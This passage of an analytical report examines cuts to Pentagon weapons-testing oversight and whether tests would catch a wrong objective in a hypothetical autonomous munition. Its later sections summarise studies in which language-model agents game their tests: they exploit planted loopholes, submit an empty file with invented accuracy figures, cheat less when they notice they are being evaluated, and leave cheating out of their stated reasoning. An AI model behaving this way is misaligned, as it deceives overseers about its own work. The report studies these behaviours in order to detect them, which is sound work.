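Estimates of the cut range from about half to three-quarters, because the published figures do not count the same posts. An official gave the original strength as 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites GAO's figure of 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The table in GAO's report adds up to 89 civilian posts, but it is the only source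 that shows where the cuts fell:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 of the 59 civilian posts it had lost, but only three of those went to air and land warfare, the two areas most likely to cover the munition.

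### What auditors and Congress found

GAO reported in June 2026 that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Breaking Defense reports a particular gap in electronic warfare. An assessor who doesn't know how a missile battery uses its radars is less likely to ask which one a radar-homing munition should attack.

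The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts do not explain every removal, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. Based on GAO's staffing figures, the office went from about three programmes per civilian post to almost six in June 2025, then back to about four in January 2026. Each action officer handles more programmes than these ratios suggest, because some posts are administrative.

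Another gap is in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for buying prototypes and weapons. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

The order also weakened the office's standing. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals, but Hegseth's order allowed it only one senior executive. Lower-ranking action officers took on the deputies' jobs as well as their own, and they may find it harder to tell a general that a service's requirement is wrong. The office also closed its directorate for policy and emerging technologies, which may help explain why the Pentagon's manual on testing AI still excludes reinforcement learning.

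GAO identified a risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not confirm any case. Its evidence comes partly from action officers, who have an interest in a larger office. But the lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because an office with fewer testers will document fewer shortfalls.

Congress responded by requiring the defense secretary to request enough money for the Director's legal duties. It also asked for a report on the effects of the cuts, but the Pentagon missed the deadline and had still not delivered one by May 2026. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and asked for the analysis behind them.

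They also objected to the office removing links to 25 years of its annual reports on 30 July. The Pentagon called this a measure to strengthen operational security. POGO found that the files were still online on 17 August and published its own links to them. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covered the lawmakers' demands. DOT&E said it sent its fiscal 2025 report to Congress in March, so legislators still receive its findings.

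DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D* records that Henninger took office as Director on 23 March 2026. In June her office was still analysing its workload and staffing.

### A buyer who oversees the tests

The Pentagon has given the people who buy weapons more control over testing. In July 2025, Hegseth told colonels and Navy captains to enable the purchase and testing of small drones, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs Widespread Use Of Expendable Drones By End Of 2026*. In November 2025, he ordered a broader overhaul of weapons buying. GAO reports that this order expressly calls for less test oversight and simpler test requirements.

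The largest change for autonomous weapons came in a memorandum of 29 June 2026, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). It covers smaller drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and boats, and autonomy software, so it would probably cover the munition. The new manager will:

- develop and refine requirements;
- decide whether a programme may enter its next stage;
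- set safety certification standards;
- oversee operational testing and decide when a system is ready for mass production;
- decide what information about the systems to classify;
- lead the Pentagon's dealings with Congress about them.

The memorandum does not mention the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Its executive board has seats for the services and the heads of acquisition and research, but not for the Director. The deputy secretary may add other members.

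The Director's legal powers still apply. But the memorandum excludes current major programmes, over which the law gives the Director the most control. For much of the manager's portfolio, independent oversight will depend on whether the Director puts a programme on the oversight list and has staff to monitor it.

Concentrating these powers has some advantages. The manager can halt fielding, to the extent the law allows, and must brief the deputy secretary on operational test results every quarter. An official in charge of many systems might also notice a conflict between them. However, if the munition's requirement were wrong, the manager might have to admit to mistakes in refining it and in approving the purchase. Hegseth also wrote in the memorandum that "speed of execution is paramount", which gives the manager a reason to be satisfied with a high count of silenced emitters.

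### The counter-drone memos

Two later memos concern weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the first, dated 28 September 2026 and released in October, requires officials to treat approval delays for these weapons as operational risks. It also has a counter-drone task force keep the central collection of hazard assessments for weapon safety reviews.

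Vincent mentions testing only as a condition for faster approval. Officials are to cut the time needed for an "authority to operate", a permission for military systems, from months to days or weeks for "tested, validated systems". Vincent does not specify who should test them or against what standard.

A corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. It also drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with a particular lawyer. The deletion may be minor, because the accompanying footnote concerns the lawyer's post. Vincent's *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) mentions no rule on testing.

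The reporting rule could affect reviewers' decisions more. Suppose a safety officer delays a counter-drone gun because it sometimes tracks friendly helicopters. The officer must now record the delay as a risk, but Vincent describes no matching duty to record the risk of approving the gun. If senior officials judged reviewers by these records, a reviewer could avoid having any risks on record by approving every weapon.

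Pentagon evaluators had planned to examine how the services followed the task force's policy on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. In June 2026 they changed the objective and renamed the project *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Department of War, 2026).

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a command that would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and let troops and engineers work together to improve weapons quickly. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives a target date of 1 October 2027. Neither that article nor Vincent's report on a planning memo of 30 November mentions testing arrangements.

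Bringing buyers and users together in one command could help prevent wrong objectives. An officer who plans air strikes would know why the engagement radar matters and could tell the engineers directly. But the command would also be judging weapons it had chosen and bought.

The planning memo includes "winning the cost exchange" in the command's mission, which usually means destroying targets worth more than the weapons used. Suppose, with invented prices, that a munition costs $50,000, a surveillance radar $300,000 and an engagement radar $3 million. In the 60 trials described earlier, each design uses munitions worth $3 million. The easy-target design destroys 54 surveillance radars worth $16.2 million, and the battery-first design destroys four engagement radars worth $12 million. The easy-target design therefore wins the exchange, even though 54 more aircraft survive with the battery-first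 design. The command would have to count the aircraft saved to identify the better design.

### Faster fixes or later discoveries?

Hegseth argues for speed because troops also die while they wait for a weapon. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Military Times. GAO found that major US weapon programmes now expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 in 2019. Enemies change tactics much faster than that. If they put more guns around an engagement radar, the munition's scoring rule may need new values within weeks.

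GAO agrees that the Pentagon is too slow, but does not put most of the blame on testing. It says tests often reveal that a programme began with unrealistic plans. It recommends involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles and asking users for feedback throughout. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026. Before the cuts, the Director's office had argued that dedicated operational tests alone could not cover complex AI and that testing should continue after fielding.

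Critics of rapid fielding reply that it leaves soldiers to discover faults in combat, as they did with the M16. A wrong objective is harder to notice than that rifle's fault, which was obvious to the soldier holding it, because a munition with the wrong objective can still destroy a radar and appear to have worked.

The dispute therefore depends largely on how quickly users would notice a fault. In the earlier trials, the battery-first design saved an average of 0.9 aircraft per raid. Suppose a full test takes as long as 20 raids and always reveals the easy-target fault, which engineers can fix immediately. If the munition is sound, fielding it without the test saves 18 aircraft during those 20 raids.

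If it has the fault, it saves none until somebody notices. With a 2 per cent chance of noticing after each raid, that takes 50 raids on average, or 30 more than the test, and costs 27 aircraft. Where *p* is the probability that the munition has the fault, fielding it immediately saves more aircraft on average if

18 × (1 − *p*) > 27 × *p*

This holds when *p* is below 40 per cent. If users have a 10 per cent chance of noticing the fault on each raid, they find it after 10 raids on average, and fielding the munition immediately is better even if it is faulty.

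These figures make immediate fielding look better than it is, because they leave out attacks on friendly radars and the raids that commanders who trust a faulty munition may order when they would otherwise have cancelled them. The figures may also make testing look better than it is, because a real test might miss the fault.

Speed is easier to defend if somebody outside the programme compares aircraft losses with the munition's record after each raid. Henninger told senators that the Pentagon needed ways to monitor AI performance over time. Her office would need reliable access to data to do this. After the 2025 order ended the contract that supported its main store of test data, the office lost access to that store for about two months. GAO has asked whether the Pentagon should build its own.

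## Would these tests catch a wrong objective?

The comparison between early fielding and testing assumed that a full test always reveals the munition's easy-target fault. Real tests reveal such faults only some of the time, depending on how readily a system exploits a flaw in its objective and whether the testers can notice it doing so.

### How often learned systems game their objectives

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score, including behaviour that nobody intended. NIST, the US government's standards institute, says developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of learned systems surprising their designers. In one, a system bypassed human oversight of a physical manipulation task. They chose the accounts for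 their interest, so the collection shows that systems game their scores, but not how often.

A score can cause trouble even if it has no obvious mistake. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) describes a drone whose score has four parts: a reward for approaching and reaching its target, and penalties for coming within an enemy's range, leaving the assigned airspace and staying under attack too long. That score is sensible for a drone that only has to reach its target intact, but if a commander used the same drone to protect a strike, the score would not reward it for doing so.

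The best evidence on rates comes from experiments on language model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had 12 models play 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. The researchers planted loopholes in the games, such as a hidden file containing the answer or a bug in the source code, and used software to flag any model that used one. On average, the models used a loophole in 17.2 per cent of three-game runs, ranging from 8.5 per cent for the best model to 28.5 per cent for the worst.

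In further tests on five of the models, cheating generally increased as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. A model's record with one kind of loophole was a poor guide to its behaviour with another. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer file but exploited the source-code bug in 28 per cent of runs.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer jobs, such as processing data and searching logs, that they could complete honestly. Exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent. In one job, a model had to train a small classifier and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its work, saw that the script never opened the classifier, and submitted an empty file with invented figures. The submission passed every automated check. Thaman caught it because a separate grader recomputed the results on hidden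 data.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers had trained by reinforcement learning, exploited loopholes at the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training, did so in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison is evidence, but not proof, that reinforcement learning encourages such exploits. Simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut exploits by 87.7 per cent.

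Other results vary even more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests run by an AI security company, gives a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs on the same benchmark, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges decided that a model had hacked its reward in 57.1 per cent of their verdicts. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

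None of these models was choosing targets, and several of the researchers planted the loopholes themselves, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a weapon would game its score. But the experiments do suggest that a system that behaves well on an easy task may game a hard one, and that a written instruction won't reliably prevent it. The closest military case is still AlphaDogfight, where agents attacked head-on because the contest score left out a training rule.

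### Four conditions for finding the fault

Testers will find a wrong objective only if four things are true:

1. The situation that triggers the fault occurs in the test.
2. Someone records what the weapon does in that situation.
3. Someone judges the record by a standard other than the flawed objective.
4. The weapon behaves in the test as it would in use.

The easy-target fault has a common trigger, a surveillance radar and an engagement radar transmitting in the same box. Other faults need more specific conditions, such as a friendly radar that nobody is defending. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, so planners are likely to include decoys, but they could easily leave out the friendly radar. They cannot test every situation. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and friendly forces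 could combine into billions or even trillions of situations.

Records have to cover the whole flight. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 recorded runs by AI agents and found reward hacking in 69 per cent of them. The agents typically did legitimate work first and exploited a loophole partway through, so neither inspecting the starting conditions nor checking the final answer would have caught the reward hacking. For the munition, the final result is a wrecked radar, and to judge that result testers also need to know which other radars the munition had detected and passed over.

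Most of the practices described so far are weakest at checking whether the objective itself is right. If the written requirement is flawed, a test against it judges the weapon by that same flawed standard. Runtime assurance enforces written limits, and under Manual 5000.101 the result depends on how officials describe the mission. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that is meant to reduce the enemy's presence by minimising the sound of gunfire, but attacks building sites and firework displays. Testers who measured noise would record those attacks as successes.

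The choice of standard can greatly change a test result. The evaluation group METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks that would take a person anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real measures of a task separately from the training reward. It gives the example of a drone that earns points for radio coverage and hovers near its users while its battery runs dangerously low, a problem that the high coverage score alone would not reveal.

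A weapon can behave differently in use than in testing because its software was updated after the trial, or because an enemy uses a tactic the testers never tried. A less ordinary cause is that the system recognises a test and changes its behaviour, as some language models do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that one model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the task measured behaviour.

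A weapon that shares information with others may also behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 language-model agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A drone swarm need not run on language models, but if it does, trials of single drones could badly underestimate how often they would cheat as a group.

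For the easy-target fault, the main practices compare like this:

| Practice | Does the trigger occur? | Does someone record the choice? | Is the standard independent? | Does the weapon behave as in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test against the written requirement | Yes, if both kinds of radar are present | Usually | No | Partly, because much of this testing is simulated |
| Operational test | Yes, if both kinds of radar are present | Probably | Only if planners count the strike aircraft | Mostly, with typical crews and a reacting enemy |
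| Legal review | Only if the trials included it | Only if the testers did | Yes, but it concerns lawfulness | As far as the trials were realistic |
| X-62A dogfights | No, there was one possible target | Yes, but little is public | Yes, pilots' norms for safe flight | Partly, with simulated weapons |
| Exercises | Seldom, because organisers often choose the target | Sometimes | Seldom | Often, if the enemy has free play |
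| Combat | Yes | Often not, if the radio link fails | Only if someone compares aircraft losses | Yes |

Operational testing comes out best, but only if its planners include the aircraft. Combat meets the same conditions at a much higher price.

### What 60 clean flights can show

Suppose testers fly the munition 60 times and record no wrong engagements, meaning attacks on friendly radars or inside the hospital's 500-metre zone. They can then be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of wrong engagements is below about 4.9 per cent, or roughly one in 20 flights, because (1 − 0.049)⁶⁰ is about 0.05.

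Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean flights, or more than eight years at ten flights a day. If each flight used up a munition at the invented price of $50,000, the munitions would cost $1.5 billion. Simulation is much cheaper, but its results depend on how accurately the simulator models real flights.

Tests can easily miss rare triggers. If a friendly radar is present on 1 per cent of real missions, 60 randomly chosen flights have a 55 per cent chance (0.99⁶⁰) of never including one. Testers would need 299 flights to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering one at least once.

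Testers are much more likely to catch this fault if they deliberately put a friendly radar in the box. If the munition attacks half the time when it encounters a friendly radar, it does so on only one random flight in 200, and 60 random flights have a 26 per cent chance of revealing the fault. Five flights with the radar in place have a 97 per cent chance.

Deliberate trials also help when the munition behaves well. If it flies 299 times with a friendly radar present and never attacks it, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it attacks fewer than 1 per cent of the friendly radars it meets. If it meets one on 1 per cent of missions, it would then attack one on fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions. Showing this without deliberately placing the radar would take about 30,000 flights. But the trials cover only one trigger, which testers must think of beforehand, and the overall rate depends on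 their estimate of how often that trigger occurs.

More test flights would not reveal the easy-target fault, because attacks on enemy surveillance radars do not count as wrong engagements. A single flight would be enough to detect it if the testers recorded whether the engagement radar was still transmitting when the aircraft arrived.

### Searching for the bad cases

The Department of Defense's guidebook matches test methods with the problems they can help to solve. For weak requirements, its list includes formal verification and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the safety method behind the risk assessment in Manual 5000.101. The list omits adversarial testing, boundary testing, recordings of the system's reasoning, assurance cases and mission-based testing. Judging by the munition example, this division seems too strict, because each of the omitted methods can expose a wrong objective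 if testers use it with the mission in mind.

In adversarial testing, testers play the enemy and try to make the weapon fail. They might surround the munition's target with decoys or put a transmitter on the hospital's roof. They could also plant loopholes, as Roth and colleagues did, by placing an undefended friendly emitter where a munition with a bad score would be likely to attack it and having the range's instruments flag any dive towards it. Such a trap can expose a wrong objective because the testers decide what counts as a mistake without using the munition's score, but it can only catch mistakes they can imagine.

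Boundary testing uses software to vary the conditions and find where behaviour changes sharply. Suppose the developers have raised the engagement radar's value to three points, and testers who don't know this gradually strengthen that radar's defences in simulation. An attack on the surveillance radar is still worth 0.9 points on average. The munition will choose the engagement radar until its chance of success there falls below 0.3, then switch to the surveillance radar.

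The testers can work out from the switch that the software values one engagement radar as much as three surveillance radars, since 0.9 divided by 0.3 is three. If they asked the commander whether that is right, the commander would say that, for this strike, destroying a surveillance radar is worth nothing while the engagement radar is working. The testers would then have used the search to find the wrong objective without reading the code.

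However, an automated search for bad outcomes needs its own definition of "bad". If it looks for simulated flights with low scores, it will find misses and malfunctions but never a clean hit on the wrong radar. A search for flights that end with a lost aircraft would find the fault almost immediately.

Unusually good scores are also worth checking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, since successful cheating raises the score. Where it found cheating, it read every run in that group of tasks and found many more attempts, most of them not successful enough to stand out. Flagging runs by high score produces many false alarms. For the munition, a 90 per cent success rate against a defended battery would be a good reason to check what it had been hitting.

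### Working back from the loss

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the control loop, from headquarters through the crew and the software to the target, with the commands passed down and the information sent back. For each command, they ask how it could cause a loss even if every part worked, and look for reasons the system might give it.

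The munition's most important command is the one to dive. If the analysts have listed the loss of a strike aircraft, they might write:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it when needed | The munition keeps circling while the engagement radar guides missiles |
| The software gives it when it causes harm | The munition spends its only warhead on a surveillance radar |
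| The timing is wrong | The munition dives after the battery has already fired |
| The dive ends too soon | The munition breaks off because the radar went silent for a moment |

The dive at a surveillance radar is the easy-target fault, which the analysts have now found on paper. When they look for its cause, they will find no broken part or false reading, so they will turn to the scoring rule. STPA can therefore expose a wrong objective before anyone builds the weapon, when the objective is still cheap to change.

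The result depends on which losses the team lists. A munitions team might list only harm the munition itself inflicts, such as a strike on a hospital, and overlook aircraft shot down by an enemy missile. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, offers a better starting point. It defines harm to include an undesirable effect on "mission outcomes".

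### Proofs and arguments

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property in every case that a model of it allows. A successful proof avoids the sampling problem because it includes the rare cases. But engineers normally prove that software meets its specification, which exposes only departures from the stated objective. For example, they could correctly prove that the easy-target design attacks only air-defence radars inside the box.

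Engineers can get more from formal verification by applying it to the requirement itself. They assume that the munition does exactly what the requirement says, add a simple model of the battery and the aircraft, and have a program search for any case in which the battery still shoots down an aircraft. The program would soon find a case where the munition destroys a surveillance radar but the engagement radar keeps working. Formal verification can therefore expose a wrong objective, provided somebody includes the aircraft in the model, which supports the guidebook's decision to list it as a remedy for weak requirements. Proofs about a learned targeting policy are much harder to obtain because, as Kapusta and colleagues note, there is typically no formal theory to guarantee how such models behave.

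An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for use, with evidence attached to each step. Kapusta and colleagues start from a top-level claim that the system will do what people want from it, within set bounds and at a tolerable level of risk. For the munition, the argument might be:

- The strike aircraft get past the battery, and the munition causes no unacceptable harm.
  - The munition keeps the engagement radar silent while the aircraft are in range.
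  - The battery cannot hit the aircraft without that radar.
  - The munition does not attack friendly radars or anything near the hospital.

The contractor's best evidence for the easy-target design is that it silenced 54 radars in 60 trials. None of the 54 was the engagement radar, so the figure doesn't support any part of the argument. A reviewer could notice this without having seen the scoring rule.

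Assurance cases also bring together reviews that usually happen separately. Kapusta and colleagues describe cybersecurity testers who look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Each group approves its own area, and neither notices that manipulated sensor data could make the robot dangerous. The munition could pass review in the same way, with lawyers confirming that its targets are lawful, safety staff that it stays in the box, and engineers that it hits what it aims at.

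A weak top-level claim would undo these advantages. If the programme office wrote "the munition suppresses radars in the box", the 54 silenced radars would support it, and the assurance case would expose only departures from that stated objective. Kapusta and colleagues' definition of effectiveness allows this claim or a stricter one, since it covers attaining "the goals of the system" as well as meeting specific mission requirements.

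### Recording why the munition chose a target

The Department of Defense warns that testers cannot properly judge an autonomous system if they have little data on its internal states, priorities and decisions. Its guidebook therefore recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which records what happens inside the software during a test. The munition's log might show that it detected the engagement radar and a surveillance radar, calculated expected scores of 0.4 and 0.9 for them, and chose the surveillance radar. Anyone who knew about the strike could quickly see the mistake.

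Such logs can also show whether a fault lies in the objective or the training. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a teaching exercise in which a learning agent moves through a simple world that contains a pit. When the pit was worth 5 points, the agent fell in because it had learned badly, even though a better route was available. When the pit was worth 20, falling in was the best way to score. The agent's behaviour looked the same in both cases, and the exercise's designers at first mistook the training fault for reward hacking. They told the cases apart by calculating the best possible behaviour for each pit value.

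Testers could do the same for the munition. If the engagement radar is worth one point, attacking the surveillance radar earns the most points under the written score, so the objective is wrong. If the engagement radar is worth three points, attacking it earns 1.2 points on average, compared with 0.9 for the surveillance radar, so a munition that still attacks the surveillance radar has learned its objective badly. More training would fix the second munition, but it would make the first attack the surveillance radar more reliably.

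Testers can easily see why software made a choice when it calculates explicit scores. A learned policy may produce only the choice, with internal numbers that nobody can interpret. Language models write out some of their reasoning, but testers cannot depend on it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model tested for cheating on hacking tasks attempted it at least some of the time. The models often wrote nothing about the cheating action in their reasoning. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When the institute asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

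A log of the munition's reasoning can expose a wrong objective, but a log that shows no sign of trouble is weak evidence that the objective is right. Testers should compare the log with an independent record of which radars were transmitting and where the munition went.

### Watching after fielding

Testing before fielding shows only how a system behaves at that point, and a system that continues to learn will change. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Somebody then has to check whether the new behavior is sensible and how it affects missions over other brown ground. The enemy will also change, even if the software stays the same. Kapusta and colleagues argue that a system should keep its assured status only while its owners keep checking it.

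Monitoring can find a wrong objective quickly if somebody writes down the expected results beforehand. The easy-target design silences a radar on 90 per cent of flights, so a commander who trusts that figure will expect the battery to be out of action in nine raids out of ten. But the battery shoots down an aircraft in every raid. If the commander were right, the probability of losing aircraft in three consecutive raids would be 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. An analyst who had the prediction would have strong grounds to investigate, though the losses could also mean that the enemy had moved in a second battery.

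Three aircraft, and perhaps their pilots, are lost before analysts make that discovery. If analysts monitored only the munition's own record of hits, they would see 90 per cent success and might never investigate. Monitoring therefore exposes a wrong objective only when it tracks the result of the mission, because the weapon's score can show only that the weapon has begun to perform worse by its own standard.

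The National Academies' report on AI testing for the US Air Force, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), describes how some developers of self-driving cars save data from the moments when the software and the human driver disagree. Air Force analysts could likewise compare a munition's choices with those of pilots and examine every flight where they differ. But the data would be hard to get, because the munition has no reliable link and destroys itself at the end of every flight. The report warns that commercial monitoring tools are built for a constant, fast connection.

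### The testers' reply

Professional testers could fairly object that operational testing already tests the requirements themselves. A weapon can meet its specifications in developmental testing and still fail its mission in operational testing, which is why militaries do both.

If a test team flew four aircraft behind the easy-target munition, it would see the fault on the first raid without knowing anything about reward functions. An experienced crew might also complain that the munition kept going after the wrong radar, even if the test plan didn't ask them to record it. Years before the fatal shootdowns of 2003, Patriot's operational tests revealed that its automatic logic misclassified aircraft.

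The reply holds only if the mission is defined broadly enough to include the need behind the requirement. If the only users in the trial are the launch crew, 54 silenced radars may satisfy both them and the contractor. The strike pilots would notice the fault, but they may not be part of the trial. Operational testers also check key performance parameters, which come from the requirement. If a munition scores well on those parameters but was never tested with aircraft, a team that follows all the rules will still give it a good report.

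Catching a wrong objective also depends on what happens after a system fails a test. In the process that the National Academies report describes, a system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing, where engineers re-evaluate its technical specifications and its ability to meet the contract. If they question the specifications, they may find that the requirement left out the aircraft, but if they only recheck the munition against the same specifications, it will pass because it has always met them.

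The report also finds that the Air Force's established test processes fail when testers apply them to AI. Its main criticism is that they treat developmental and operational testing as separate phases, whereas AI software needs repeated retraining and testing after fielding. This weakens any plan that relies on one operational test near the end, because an update the following month could change which radar the munition prioritizes, and somebody would have to fly the aircraft behind it again. The finding isn't about wrong objectives, though, and it doesn't refute the testers' reply.
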